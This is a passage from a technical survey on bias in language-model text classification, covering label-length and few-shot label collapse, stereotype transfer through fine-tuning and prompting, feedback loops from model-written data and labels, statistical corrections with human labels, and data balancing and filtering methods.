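Each extra token multiplies a label's probability by a number below one, which puts long labels at a disadvantage. Suppose a model that sorts questions by topic gives "Health", a single token, a probability of 0.10. It gives "Business" 0.15, then "&" 0.60, then "Finance" 0.99. The product is 0.089, so "Health" scores higher even though "Business" was the likelier first word. A common correction replaces the product with the geometric mean, here the cube root of the product, which is 0.45. "Business & Finance" now scores more than four times as high as "Health", largely because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &".

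Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense saw both errors when they ran Llama 3.1 8B on a set of Yahoo questions. The model heavily over-predicted "Health" and "Sports" with plain products, and it over-predicted labels with predictable endings, such as "Business & Finance", with geometric means.

Label length is mainly a concern for tasks with many descriptive labels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense corrected for both length and the model's prior preference, using a type of calibration method explained in a later section. With five examples in the prompt, the correction raised Llama 3.1's average F1 over eight datasets from 54.2 to 63.5. On a collection of newsgroup posts with 20 topics, F1 rose from 41.0 to 67.7, but on two datasets with only four or five simple labels, the correction made the results worse.

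### How the examples in a prompt shift the answer

Users often add a few labelled examples to a prompt (few-shot prompting), and these examples introduce biases of their own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise 2021 work by Tony Zhao, Eric Wallace and others, which found that models favour labels that appear often in the prompt (majority bias) or near its end (recency bias).

A good deal of bias remains even after the examples are balanced to remove the majority bias. Guo and Yuan gave five models of eight to nine billion parameters prompts with equal or nearly equal numbers of examples for two labels. Two of the models, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, generate text from left to right, while the other three are LLaDA diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several steps. To isolate the effect of the label words, they kept the same sentiment examples and replaced "positive" and "negative"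 with pairs such as "fast" and "slow".

Label collapse is when a model gives nearly the same answer whatever the input. With eight examples in alternating order, Llama-3 gave one label at least 80% of the time on 13 of 18 usable word pairs, and Qwen3.5 did so on 7 of 20. All five models handled "strong" and "weak" well, but with "circle" and "square", "circle" made up more than 80% of the answers in 170 of 172 tests.

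The models were also biased when the labels were ordinary words rather than arbitrary ones such as "circle". On test sets split evenly between the two classes, Llama-3 answered "positive" 91% of the time and Qwen3.5 88%. With four or more examples in any order, Qwen3.5 chose "safe" over "unsafe" at most 3% of the time, so a moderation filter that behaved this way would block almost everything.

The prompts probably caused part of the failure, because they contained only sentences and labels, with no description of the task. Pecher and colleagues tried fuller prompts, which made one Llama model much more accurate but did not help every model. The collapse rates therefore show what can happen with a bare prompt, and a careful prompt may do much better.

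Accuracy alone doesn't reveal a collapse. On a balanced test, a collapsed model scores about 50%, the same as random guessing. On Civil Comments, a model that had collapsed onto "not toxic" would score about 89%, which could be mistaken for good performance. Collapsed models often still distinguish the texts, but a large fixed offset hides this in their answers. In 36 of 45 collapsed cases, subtracting a single constant from every separation restored the accuracy.

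Changing the order of the examples in the prompt can reverse the preferred label. With "ancient" and "modern" as labels and the examples alternating, Llama-3 answered "ancient" 98% of the time. When examples with the same label were grouped together, all five models answered "modern" at least 83% of the time. Adding examples helped only in some cases. With "safe" and "unsafe" as labels, Llama-3 gradually moved back towards balance, while Qwen3.5 did not change.

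Larger models are also sensitive to the layout of the prompt. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten of these models to rate 200 film reviews on a five-point scale, with 25 examples in the prompt. They changed the layout in three ways and counted how many ratings changed.

| Change to the prompt | Fewest answers changed | Most answers changed |
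| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing the scale, so that 1 means "very positive" | 8.5% (GPT-5.4) | 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Reordering the examples | 10% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 33% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Moving some or all examples after the review | 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 61.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

With all the examples after the review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 26 points of accuracy. The percentages count any change, including one from "positive" to "very positive", so they measure instability rather than a lean towards one label. Some of the instability is random. When the models sampled their answers at random, as deployed systems usually do, reversing the scale had a clearly larger effect than the variation between identical runs for six of the ten models.

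Good accuracy doesn't guarantee stable answers. In tests that started from a smaller Qwen3 model, cutting the instructions to a minimum lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, but the share of answers that changed with the scale rose by 48.8 points.

### What fine-tuning keeps of a stereotype

Language models learn stereotypes, which, unlike a general preference for a label, affect groups differently. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.1 preferred a stereotyped completion about gender to an anti-stereotyped one 77% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The bias transfer hypothesis is that associations like these carry over from the pretrained model into the classifiers built on it. If so, it would be best to remove bias from the pretrained model, since one repair would help every later use.

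Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the hypothesis on two classification tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from Bias in Bios, with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxicity in nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For occupations, they measured the pretrained model's bias by comparing the probabilities of short sentences:

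pronoun bias = log[P("she is a surgeon") / P("she is a …")] − log[P("he is a surgeon") / P("he is a …")]

The dots stand for the occupation, which is hidden to correct for one pronoun being more common than the other. A negative value means the model associates surgeons with men. After fine-tuning, they divided the true positive rate for women by the rate for men in each occupation. For toxicity, they first measured how negative the model's completions were for sentences about each of 50 identity terms. Later, they measured how often the classifier flagged harmless comments containing each term.

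Steed and colleagues then altered the pretrained model before fine-tuning it. In one version, they added random noise to its word embeddings. In another, they used a debiasing algorithm that estimates the direction in which embeddings differ by gender and removes it. In the most drastic version, they discarded pretraining and started from random parameters.

On the biographies, none of these interventions changed the bias much. Male surgeons remained 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be recognised, however strongly the debiasing algorithm was applied. The model without pretraining had nearly the same pattern of gaps across occupations as the ordinary pretrained model, with a correlation of 0.93. Pretraining made the classifier more accurate (86.3% against 80.4%), but the labelled biographies were enough to produce the gender gaps without it. On the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping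 pretraining reduced the typical bias a little, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay", did not shrink.

A regression also linked the classifiers' bias more strongly to the dataset than to the pretrained model. A 10% rise in the share of women among an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of true positive rates. Reducing the pretrained pronoun bias by 0.3, about as much as the debiasing algorithm did for nurses, was associated with a rise of only 0.5%. For toxicity, a 10% rise in the share of toxic comments among those mentioning an identity was associated with a 6.3% rise in false positives, compared with 3.7% for a large increase in the pretrained model's negativity.

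Before Steed and colleagues accounted for the labelled data, the bias of the pretrained model correlated with that of the classifier, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. They explain the correlation by cultural patterns that appear in both the web text used for pretraining and the biographies used for fine-tuning. These shared patterns can make the two biases similar even if neither causes the other.

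The simplest corrections to the labelled data failed to correct the bias. Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, but the pattern of gaps stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. They also deleted comments that mentioned identity terms. After they removed every such comment, the pretrained model's pattern of false positives still correlated at 0.93 with the original, while the correlation for a model without pretraining fell to 0.09.

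Pretraining can give a classifier associations that are missing from the labelled data. The fine-tuned classifier labelled a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suspect that it would do so even if the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data, because people often use it as an insult on the web. The classifier also learns which words are related during pretraining, so it can still identify a group from indirect clues after the obvious ones are removed.

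Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found support for the second point when they repeated much of the study with BERT. Changing the pretrained model or balancing the pronouns again made little difference. But when they deleted the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's embeddings from the biographies, the gap shrank in every occupation. Balancing the pronouns changes how many biographies of women there are in each occupation, but not the wording that the classifier learns from.

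The finding of "little effect" applies more to the pattern of bias than to its size. A correlation of 0.94 means that the occupations with the largest gaps kept the largest gaps, but it would be just as high if every gap had halved. When identity terms were deleted, the pretrained model's false positives fell by 7.2% for each 10% fall in mentions.

### Why prompting gives a different result

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) calls it dangerous to assume that a pretrained model's own bias hardly matters, because many users now prompt a model without fine-tuning it. The study by Steed and colleagues could suggest that assumption.

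Researchers tested Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B on 3,160 sentences from WinoBias, a set in which a pronoun refers to one of two people named by occupation. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They did this once by comparing the probabilities of the two occupations as a continuation of the text, and once with a multiple-choice question. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. In a question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but only 0.42 for nationality. Like classification, both tasks ask for a choice from a short list, but neither assigns texts to classes.

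Prompting with a question changed the size of the bias more than its pattern. In the larger Llama 3 model, the average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points when the researchers switched from plain continuation to a question, but the correlation stayed at 0.94. In the smaller model, the switch reduced the bias from 27.7 to 7.3 points on sentences where grammar determines the answer, but raised it slightly on ambiguous sentences, from 46.0 to 48.7. Prompting helped the model use the evidence in a sentence, but when there was none, the model still followed the stereotype.

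Examples in the prompt could weaken the bias, but the correlation remained strong. Sivakumar and colleagues gave the smaller Llama model 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes, with more for the occupations where it was most biased. The average bias fell from 27.8 to 15.1 points, but the correlation was still 0.91. They also added false generalisations to the prompt, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. This made the correlation negative in the two Llama models and Mistral, which means it tended to reverse the stereotypes rather than remove them. In Falcon the correlation stayed at 0.87. None of the prompts they tried worked consistently across models and groups.

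The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Steed and colleagues | Sivakumar and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | RoBERTa, which predicts hidden words from both sides | Much larger models that predict the next word |
| Adaptation | Fine-tuning on labelled data | Prompts only |
| Model's parameters | Changed by the task | Fixed |
| Tasks | Text classification | Pronoun resolution and question answering |
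| Measure of bias | Different before and after | The same before and after |
| Evidence | Altered the pretrained model and observed the classifier | Compared two outputs of one model |

The second and third rows probably matter most. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters towards the patterns in many thousands of labelled examples, whereas prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The same parameters then produce both the plain continuation and the answer to the question, so we should expect the two to resemble each other. Using one measure for both also makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

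The type of evidence also differs. Steed and colleagues found a correlation at first too, but it mostly disappeared once they accounted for the labelled data. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause, but a fine-tuning dataset can't explain their correlation, because the parameters were fixed and the simplest prompts contained no labelled data.

So the bias transfer hypothesis describes prompted models much better than fine-tuned ones. A developer who fine-tunes should look first at the labelled data, while one who only prompts should test the model itself. Neither study shows what happens in intermediate cases, such as when a developer fine-tunes a very large model on a few hundred examples.

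### Predicting occupations without labelled examples

Occupation prediction on Bias in Bios directly tests stereotypes in prompted classification. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) removed the names and pronouns from the biographies and inserted each of 470 first names in turn. They used 135 biographies of women and 135 of men for each of the 28 occupations, which made more than 3.5 million prompts for each of four models. The prompts contained no labelled examples (zero-shot prompting). Only the name changed, so any difference in predictions between names must come from the model's associations with them.

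For each occupation, An and colleagues correlated the proportion of women among people with a given name with the true positive rate for that name. For Llama 3.1, the correlation was 0.68 for dietitians, 93% of whom are women in the data, and −0.55 for pastors, 24% of whom are women. The model recognised dietitians more often when they had women's names and pastors more often when they had men's. The correlations measure how consistent the effect is, not how many people it would affect.

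One such error involved the biography of someone who writes religious books for sports fans. Llama 3.1 labelled this person a pastor under the names Luis and Logan and a journalist under Alejandra and Khadijah. For another biography, of someone who runs a nutrition coaching practice, the prediction was "dietitian" for Bonnie and "personal trainer" for Hunter, although the text mentions the writer's pregnancy.

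An and colleagues also tried to predict these errors from the model's embeddings. They found a direction that separates words such as "she" and "he", and measured where each name fell along it. Across occupations, the results correlated moderately with the observed bias, at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. But they missed real bias for nurses and journalists, and indicated bias that wasn't observed for physicians and accountants. A developer therefore still has to test the model's predictions directly.

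Group averages are hard to compare in zero-shot classification because a model with a smaller gap between groups can also be less accurate. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 open models on 30,000 of the biographies, without swapping names, and allowed them to answer only with one of the 28 occupations. To measure the gap, it took the absolute difference between the shares of women and men predicted to have each occupation, added up these differences and halved the total. A small Qwen2.5 model had a gap of 28.3% and an accuracy of 47.1%, while a SmolLM2 model had a gap of 13.3% but an accuracy of only 28.7%.

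The smaller gap isn't necessarily a sign of fairness. Professors make up 30.0% of the biographies, so a model that always predicted "professor" would be more accurate than SmolLM2 and have no gap. A perfect classifier would have a gap, since the women and men in the data hold different jobs. Severe label bias can therefore hide a stereotype when bias is measured by this gap, and true positive rates for each occupation would be more informative.

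### Where the stereotypes enter during training

Small models make it possible to follow bias through pretraining. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained compact BERT-like models on about 100 million words. The models' measured bias developed mostly early in training, then levelled off while their language ability kept improving. Words for men made up 2.07% of the training text and words for women 1.03%, compared with 1.83% and 1.30% in a reconstruction of BERT's training text.

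Trhlik and colleagues then added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, which clearly reduced the bias. Adding the same number of randomly chosen sentences reduced it only a little, so balancing the genders mattered more than adding text. They measured whether the models preferred stereotyped sentences and did not test a classifier. The results of Steed and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit could disappear during fine-tuning.

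Most models that people prompt have also been through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and give preferred kinds of answers. This seems to leave much of the bias from pretraining in place. Sivakumar and colleagues compared models' occupational biases before and after instruction training and found correlations of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement rather than stereotypes about groups. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

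Post-training can still shift the overall level of a bias. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed OLMo 3, whose developer has released its training data and intermediate versions. In a generation task, OLMo 3 wrote short narratives about people in 15 occupations, and another model judged whether each person was a man or a woman. In one part of the study, the prompt did not mention gender.

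Compared with the pretrained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferred answers and 3.14 times as high after training on tasks with checkable solutions. If a model had started with women in half its stories, odds 3.14 times as high would mean women in 76% of them.

The first post-training dataset, with about 2.1 million examples, was an obvious possible cause of the shift. Gadhia and colleagues counted its gendered words and found 7.7% more female than male ones. A model that started with women in half of its stories and matched that surplus would reach only about 52%, a much smaller shift than the one observed. Mentions of the 15 occupations in the same data were mostly male, which should have pushed the model toward men. As in the experiments on balancing biographies, simple counts of gender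 in the training data predicted the trained model's behaviour poorly.

The prompts may explain some of the first increase. The pretrained model could not follow instructions, so its prompt was the opening of a first-person text to continue, while the later versions were asked to write a narrative. The later versions all had the same type of prompt, but the uncertainty ranges around their three figures overlap, so the evidence for a shift after pretraining is stronger than the evidence for a steady rise from stage to stage.

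The occupational stereotypes persisted despite the general increase in female characters. Across all versions, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist. These narratives don't directly measure a classifier's true positive rates, but a classifier could learn their stereotypes if a developer used them as training examples.

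## Training on text and labels written by other models

Developers often have a language model write or label the training examples for a smaller classifier, because human annotators are slow and expensive. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) compared a simple classifier trained only on model-written examples with open models prompted to do the classification directly. The classifier did about as well or better on every task except sentiment. It also costs less to run, because the developer pays for the examples once instead of paying to prompt a model for every text.

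The new classifier also learns any bias in those examples. If its output later ends up in training data, a feedback loop forms in which each model learns from the biased text or labels produced by the one before it.

### How far the loop can go

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a dataset that grows in rounds. Each round adds some examples labelled by people and some labelled by the latest model, and a new model then trains on all the data. In one example, the data contain twice as many nurses as doctors, and the two can't be told apart from the pictures, so the most accurate classifier labels everyone a nurse. If people label a third of the new examples and the model labels the rest, the share of examples labelled as nurses rises from 67% towards 89%.

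A model that instead picked labels at random, in proportion to its probabilities, would keep the share at 67%, but it would label only 56% of the pictures correctly, compared with 67% for the classifier that always answers "nurse".

Suppose training never makes a model more than δ more biased than its data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that amplification, measured against the original human labels, then stays within a limit:

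maximum amplification = δ × (m + k)/m

The bias reaches its limit when it stops changing from one round to the next. Let *b* be the excess bias in the data at that point, and δ the bias each model adds. If the new labels include m from people, with no excess bias, and k from the model, with b + δ, then b = (b + δ) × k/(m + k), which gives b = δ × k/m. The next model's bias is b + δ, which is the limit. If δ is 2 points, the limit is 4 points when people write half of the new labels and 20 points when they write a tenth, and there is no limit when they write none.

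The proof assumes that the model supplies only labels and that the inputs keep coming from the same source. In one of the image experiments, retraining on the growing dataset made the classifier both more accurate and more biased, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

### Testing "fairness collapse"

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested a loop in which the model also writes the text. Earlier research had described model collapse, in which models repeatedly trained on their own output get worse, partly because rare words and ideas disappear. Proskurina and colleagues propose that bias grows before this damage becomes visible, and call this fairness collapse.

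Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, was trained to predict the next token in 27,752 human-written biographies from Bias in Bios. Each of the 28 occupations had the same number of biographies, but the numbers of women and men within each could differ. The trained model then generated a replacement dataset in one of two ways. With prefixes, it continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so it wrote about half of the text. With few-shot generation, it wrote a whole biography from a prompt containing three human-written examples from the same occupation.

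Each experiment ran for five rounds of generating text and training on it. In recursive training, one model keeps learning across rounds, so changes accumulate in its parameters. In iterative training, every round starts from the same initial model, and the previous round's model only supplies the text.

To measure bias, Proskurina and colleagues prompted each model to choose between the correct occupation and a related one, such as nurse and physician, for new human biographies. They combined the true positive rate (TPR) gaps into one figure:

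equal-opportunity gap = √(average over occupations of (TPR for men − TPR for women)²)

Squaring prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling and gives large gaps more weight. The table shows the result in percentage points. The starting value is the gap after the initial training on human biographies.

| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
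| Prefix, recursive | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Few-shot, recursive | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Prefix, iterative | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Few-shot, iterative | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |
| Human text only | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – |

The last row is the best evidence that model-written text widens the gap. More training on the human biographies left the gap slightly below its starting value, while training on model-written text raised it in all 20 results.

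Recursive training did not clearly produce a larger gap than iterative training. Averaged over the five rounds, the gap with prefixes was 17.4 points in recursive training and 17.1 in iterative training. With few-shot generation, it was 15.6 points in recursive training and 17.9 in iterative training. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that iterative training partly limits the problem, but their few-shot results show a larger gap with iterative training.

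In the second row, the gap shrank from 18.82 to 13.45, but accuracy also dropped from 78.9% to 71.7%. The smaller gap is probably not an improvement, since random guessing would produce no gap.

The trends for individual occupations are uneven. In recursive training with prefixes, the gap against male nurses grew from 9 to 43 points over the five rounds, and the gap against female attorneys grew from 21 to 49. But the gap against female physicians went from 5 points in round three to 44 in round four and back to 12 in round five. Without that jump, the peak of 20.37 would have been about 18.6. The results have no error ranges, so some of these changes may be noise.

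The claim that fairness degrades before quality is harder to support. One of the quality measures was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. It fell from 16.1 to 10.6 in recursive training with prefixes, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's training text. Text written by a model tends to be easy for a similar model to predict, so low perplexity is weak evidence of quality.

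The other general measure was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In the same runs, the score fell from 42.1% to 33.8% by round four, when the gap peaked. With few-shot generation, it ended at 24.6%, about the same as guessing among four options. But the score also fell in the human-only runs, to 34.6%, which means that much of the loss comes from repeatedly training a small model on biographies, whoever wrote them.

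The early rounds support the claim better. After one round of iterative training with prefixes, the gap had risen by more than four points, while MMLU and accuracy had barely changed. But the initial training on human biographies had already raised the gap from 10.32 to 13.18, so a rise of about three points can happen without model-written text. The experiments show that model-written text can widen the gap early, but they don't establish that a wider gap is a reliable early warning of model collapse. The experiments also used a small prompted model on pairs of occupations, an easier task than choosing among all 28.

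### Mixing human and model-written examples

Developers can also mix model-written examples with human ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,600 biographies of people in six occupations. The share written by the model itself ranged from zero to half. Some of the prompts used to generate these biographies specified a gender, a culture or a name, and others gave only the occupation.

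On human-written test biographies, adding model-written text raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women. This narrowed the gap, because the model was more accurate on women to begin with. Accuracy ranged from roughly 80% to 82% for men and from 84.5% to 87% for women. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the gap as wider. These figures are averages over six occupations, which could hide a gap against male nurses and another against female software engineers.

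When the prompt gave only an occupation, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six occupations, including software engineering, so counting women and men in the generated text would not have predicted the shift. In a five-round version of the experiment, Li and colleagues mixed new human-written biographies with an equal number of model-written ones in each round, and accuracy declined for both genders.

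The direction of the bias can also depend on the model. After training on biographies it had written, Llama raised its salary recommendations more for men than for women. In a larger experiment, GPT-4o-mini raised them for women and lowered them for men.

Model-written text can also help. *PersonaHate* (2026) used several models to write hate-speech examples about many identity groups, and detectors trained on these examples became more robust across groups. Covering many groups and using several models each helped beyond the benefit of having more data. When detectors often missed hate speech against a group, training on examples about all groups worked better than training on examples about that group alone.

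### When models write the labels

When a model labels texts written by people, its random errors partly average out over many examples, but a classifier trained on those labels learns the systematic errors as if they were part of the task.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair had the same content, but one was in Standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). On average, the models labelled the AAVE version toxic 9 points more often, angry 15 points more often and professional 77 points less often. All 19 models labelled the AAVE versions professional less often, and 18 labelled them toxic more often, so switching models would be unlikely to remove either bias.

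Suppose that 10% of comments in each dialect are toxic, but a model labels 10% of the standard comments and 19% of the AAVE comments as toxic. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would flag AAVE comments almost twice as often as standard ones. It would show no errors and no bias amplification when tested against the same model's labels, so the bias could be detected only by testing against independent labels.

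Classifiers trained on human labels have reproduced the annotators' bias, though Törnberg did not train one on the models' labels. In a 2019 study described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and others examined hate-speech datasets in which annotators had labelled AAVE tweets offensive more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label AAVE tweets offensive as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if the researchers told them its probable dialect, so human labels aren't a neutral standard either.

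Two other studies examined whose judgements models match, while Törnberg examined whose writing they penalise. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no clear tendency for models to agree more with annotators of a particular gender, race or level of education. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) ran 21 tests for differences in model error between groups of annotators, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. These findings can be consistent with Törnberg's, because a model could agree equally often with Black and White annotators and still rate AAVE too harshly.

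Systematic errors also distort statistics calculated from the labels, even when most labels are right. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models label data for 37 social-science tasks and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, most of them about differences between groups. Judged against results from human labels, the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest models' labels about 50%. In one task, some models' labels led to the wrong conclusion half the time despite an F1 score of 0.93. A few errors concentrated in one group can create or hide a difference between groups. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o, so current models may do better.

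### What a small sample of human labels can correct

If people label a random sample of the texts, a researcher can estimate the model's systematic error and subtract it. For a simple percentage, prediction-powered inference (PPI) works like this:

corrected share = share according to the model, over all texts + average of (human label − model label) over the sample

Suppose a model labels 19% of 10,000 comments as toxic. In a sample of 500 of those comments, the model labels 18% as toxic and people label 11%. Subtracting this 7-point difference from 19% gives a corrected estimate of 12%.

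Design-based supervised learning (DSL) instead corrects each label. It first predicts the human label from the model's label and other information about the text, then adjusts the prediction wherever a human label exists:

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / (probability of selecting the text for human labelling)

The second term is zero for texts without a human label. If the prediction for a comment is 0.3, the selection probability is 5% and a person labels the comment toxic (1), the corrected label is 0.3 + 0.7/0.05, or 14.3. This makes no sense as a label for one comment, but if the comment is toxic, its corrected label averages 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 14.3 = 1 over all possible samples.

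Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues compared the two methods in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), using four datasets, including Bias in Bios, and labels from BERT and three newer models. They estimated how features of the texts relate to a label and measured how far these estimates were from those based on human labels for every text. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels. Above that, PPI was on average more accurate than using the human labels alone, and DSL was usually more accurate than PPI. But on a dataset about misinformation, DSL did worse than the human labels alone, and the researchers could not identify why.

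Baumann and colleagues are less positive. Without correction, model labels produced false positives in 30% to 38% of cases where there was no real effect, even with some human labels mixed in. Using only 100 human labels, without model labels, reduced this to around 10%. DSL and a similar method also reduced false positives, but they missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture. The two studies disagree partly because they use different measures. An estimate can be closer to the truth on average and still be too uncertain to be statistically significant.

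Both studies correct statistical estimates, but neither trains a classifier on corrected labels. Small random samples also give imprecise error estimates for rare groups. If 4% of comments mention a particular identity, a random sample of 500 contains about 20 of them, so one disputed label changes the group's estimated error rate by five percentage points. DSL allows texts to have different chances of selection, as long as each chance is known, so a developer who knows which groups matter can have people label more comments that mention them.

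## Removing bias from the data before training

Data curation reduces bias by changing a dataset's examples before training. Developers drop, repeat, rewrite or add examples, then train a classifier in the standard way. This addresses skew in which examples the dataset contains, such as the many contradictions in SNLI that use "no" or "never". Human labels can correct wrong labels, but they don't help with this kind of skew because the labels are already right. Curation also suits customers of a commercial training service, who may control only the data.

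### Balancing

Undersampling discards examples at random from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. Oversampling repeats examples from the smaller groups until they match the largest. Fixed weights leave the examples alone but multiply the loss on each one:

weight = number of examples / (number of groups × size of the example's group)

The table applies all three to the invented surgeon data from the first section.

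| Group | Original | Kept by undersampling | Discarded | Copies of each when oversampling | Fixed weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, surgeons | 80 | 20 | 60 | 6 | 3.1 |
| Women, surgeons | 20 | 20 | 0 | 24 | 12.5 |
| Men, other occupations | 420 | 20 | 400 | 1 or 2 | 0.6 |
| Women, other occupations | 480 | 20 | 460 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 920 | | |

After balancing, surgeons carry the same weight among the women as among the men, so gender no longer predicts the label. But undersampling discards 92% of the data, because every group is cut to the size of the smallest, the twenty women surgeons. The loss can be almost as severe in practice. To balance biographies by gender and occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues dropped seven occupations with fewer than 1,000 training biographies for at least one gender and sampled 1,000 per gender from the other 21. This reduced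 258,370 biographies to 42,000. Oversampling keeps all the text, but a large network may memorise the twenty biographies that are repeated 24 times in each pass.

Balancing is simple but still effective. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that undersampling and reweighting matched much more complex methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them. A developer who can label only a few thousand examples by group should therefore label the validation set.

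Undersampling and fixed weights produce the same balance but can have different effects on large networks. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues compared them on image and synthetic data in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). Larger networks made more errors on the worst group than smaller ones when trained with weights, but fewer when trained on undersampled data. On a set of celebrity photographs, a large network trained on undersampled data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small network trained with weights, although their average errors were almost equal. A likely reason is that a large network can fit every training example, and once the loss on an example is close to zero, even a weight of 12.5 changes it little.

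Results on text are less encouraging. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of balancing on MNLI, grouping examples by label and by whether they contained negation words. Worst-group accuracy was 67.2% with standard training, 67.8% with undersampling and 68.4% with resampling that kept the dataset the same size. Undersampling also lowered the average accuracy across groups from 80.9% to 73.6%, whereas on a task of classifying hair colour in photographs, undersampling raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 88.3%.

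Balancing also corrects only the attribute the developer balances, and it leaves the wording of the texts unchanged. That may be why it barely altered the pattern of gender gaps in the study by Steed and colleagues.

### Filtering out predictable examples

Balancing requires someone to name the groups. Adversarial filtering instead removes whatever a simple classifier finds too easy, on the assumption that easy examples are the ones containing shortcuts. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed a version called AFLite, which works as follows:

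1. Fine-tune a language model on a random 10% of the data, use it to turn the remaining examples into embeddings, and set the 10% aside.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the other.
3. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, up to a fixed number, and return to step 2.

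An example that the classifiers label correctly in 38 of 40 attempts scores 0.95 and would probably be removed in the first round. The process stops when too few examples score above a threshold or when the dataset reaches a minimum size.

Le Bras and colleagues reduced SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000 and trained RoBERTa on those that remained. They tested the model on the HANS sentence pairs for which the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each of the three versions of the rule.

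| Training data | All words appear in the premise | Unbroken stretch of the premise | Grammatical unit of the premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 550,000 examples | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| 182,000 chosen at random | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| 182,000 kept by AFLite | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

The random sample is an important comparison because it shows that a smaller dataset does not help by itself. The filtered result in the last column is less certain than it looks because it varied by about 15 points between runs. The gains were also smaller on a set of linguistic test sentences, where filtering slightly improved accuracy on word meaning and logic but lowered it from 72.6% to 69.9% on questions about who did what to whom.

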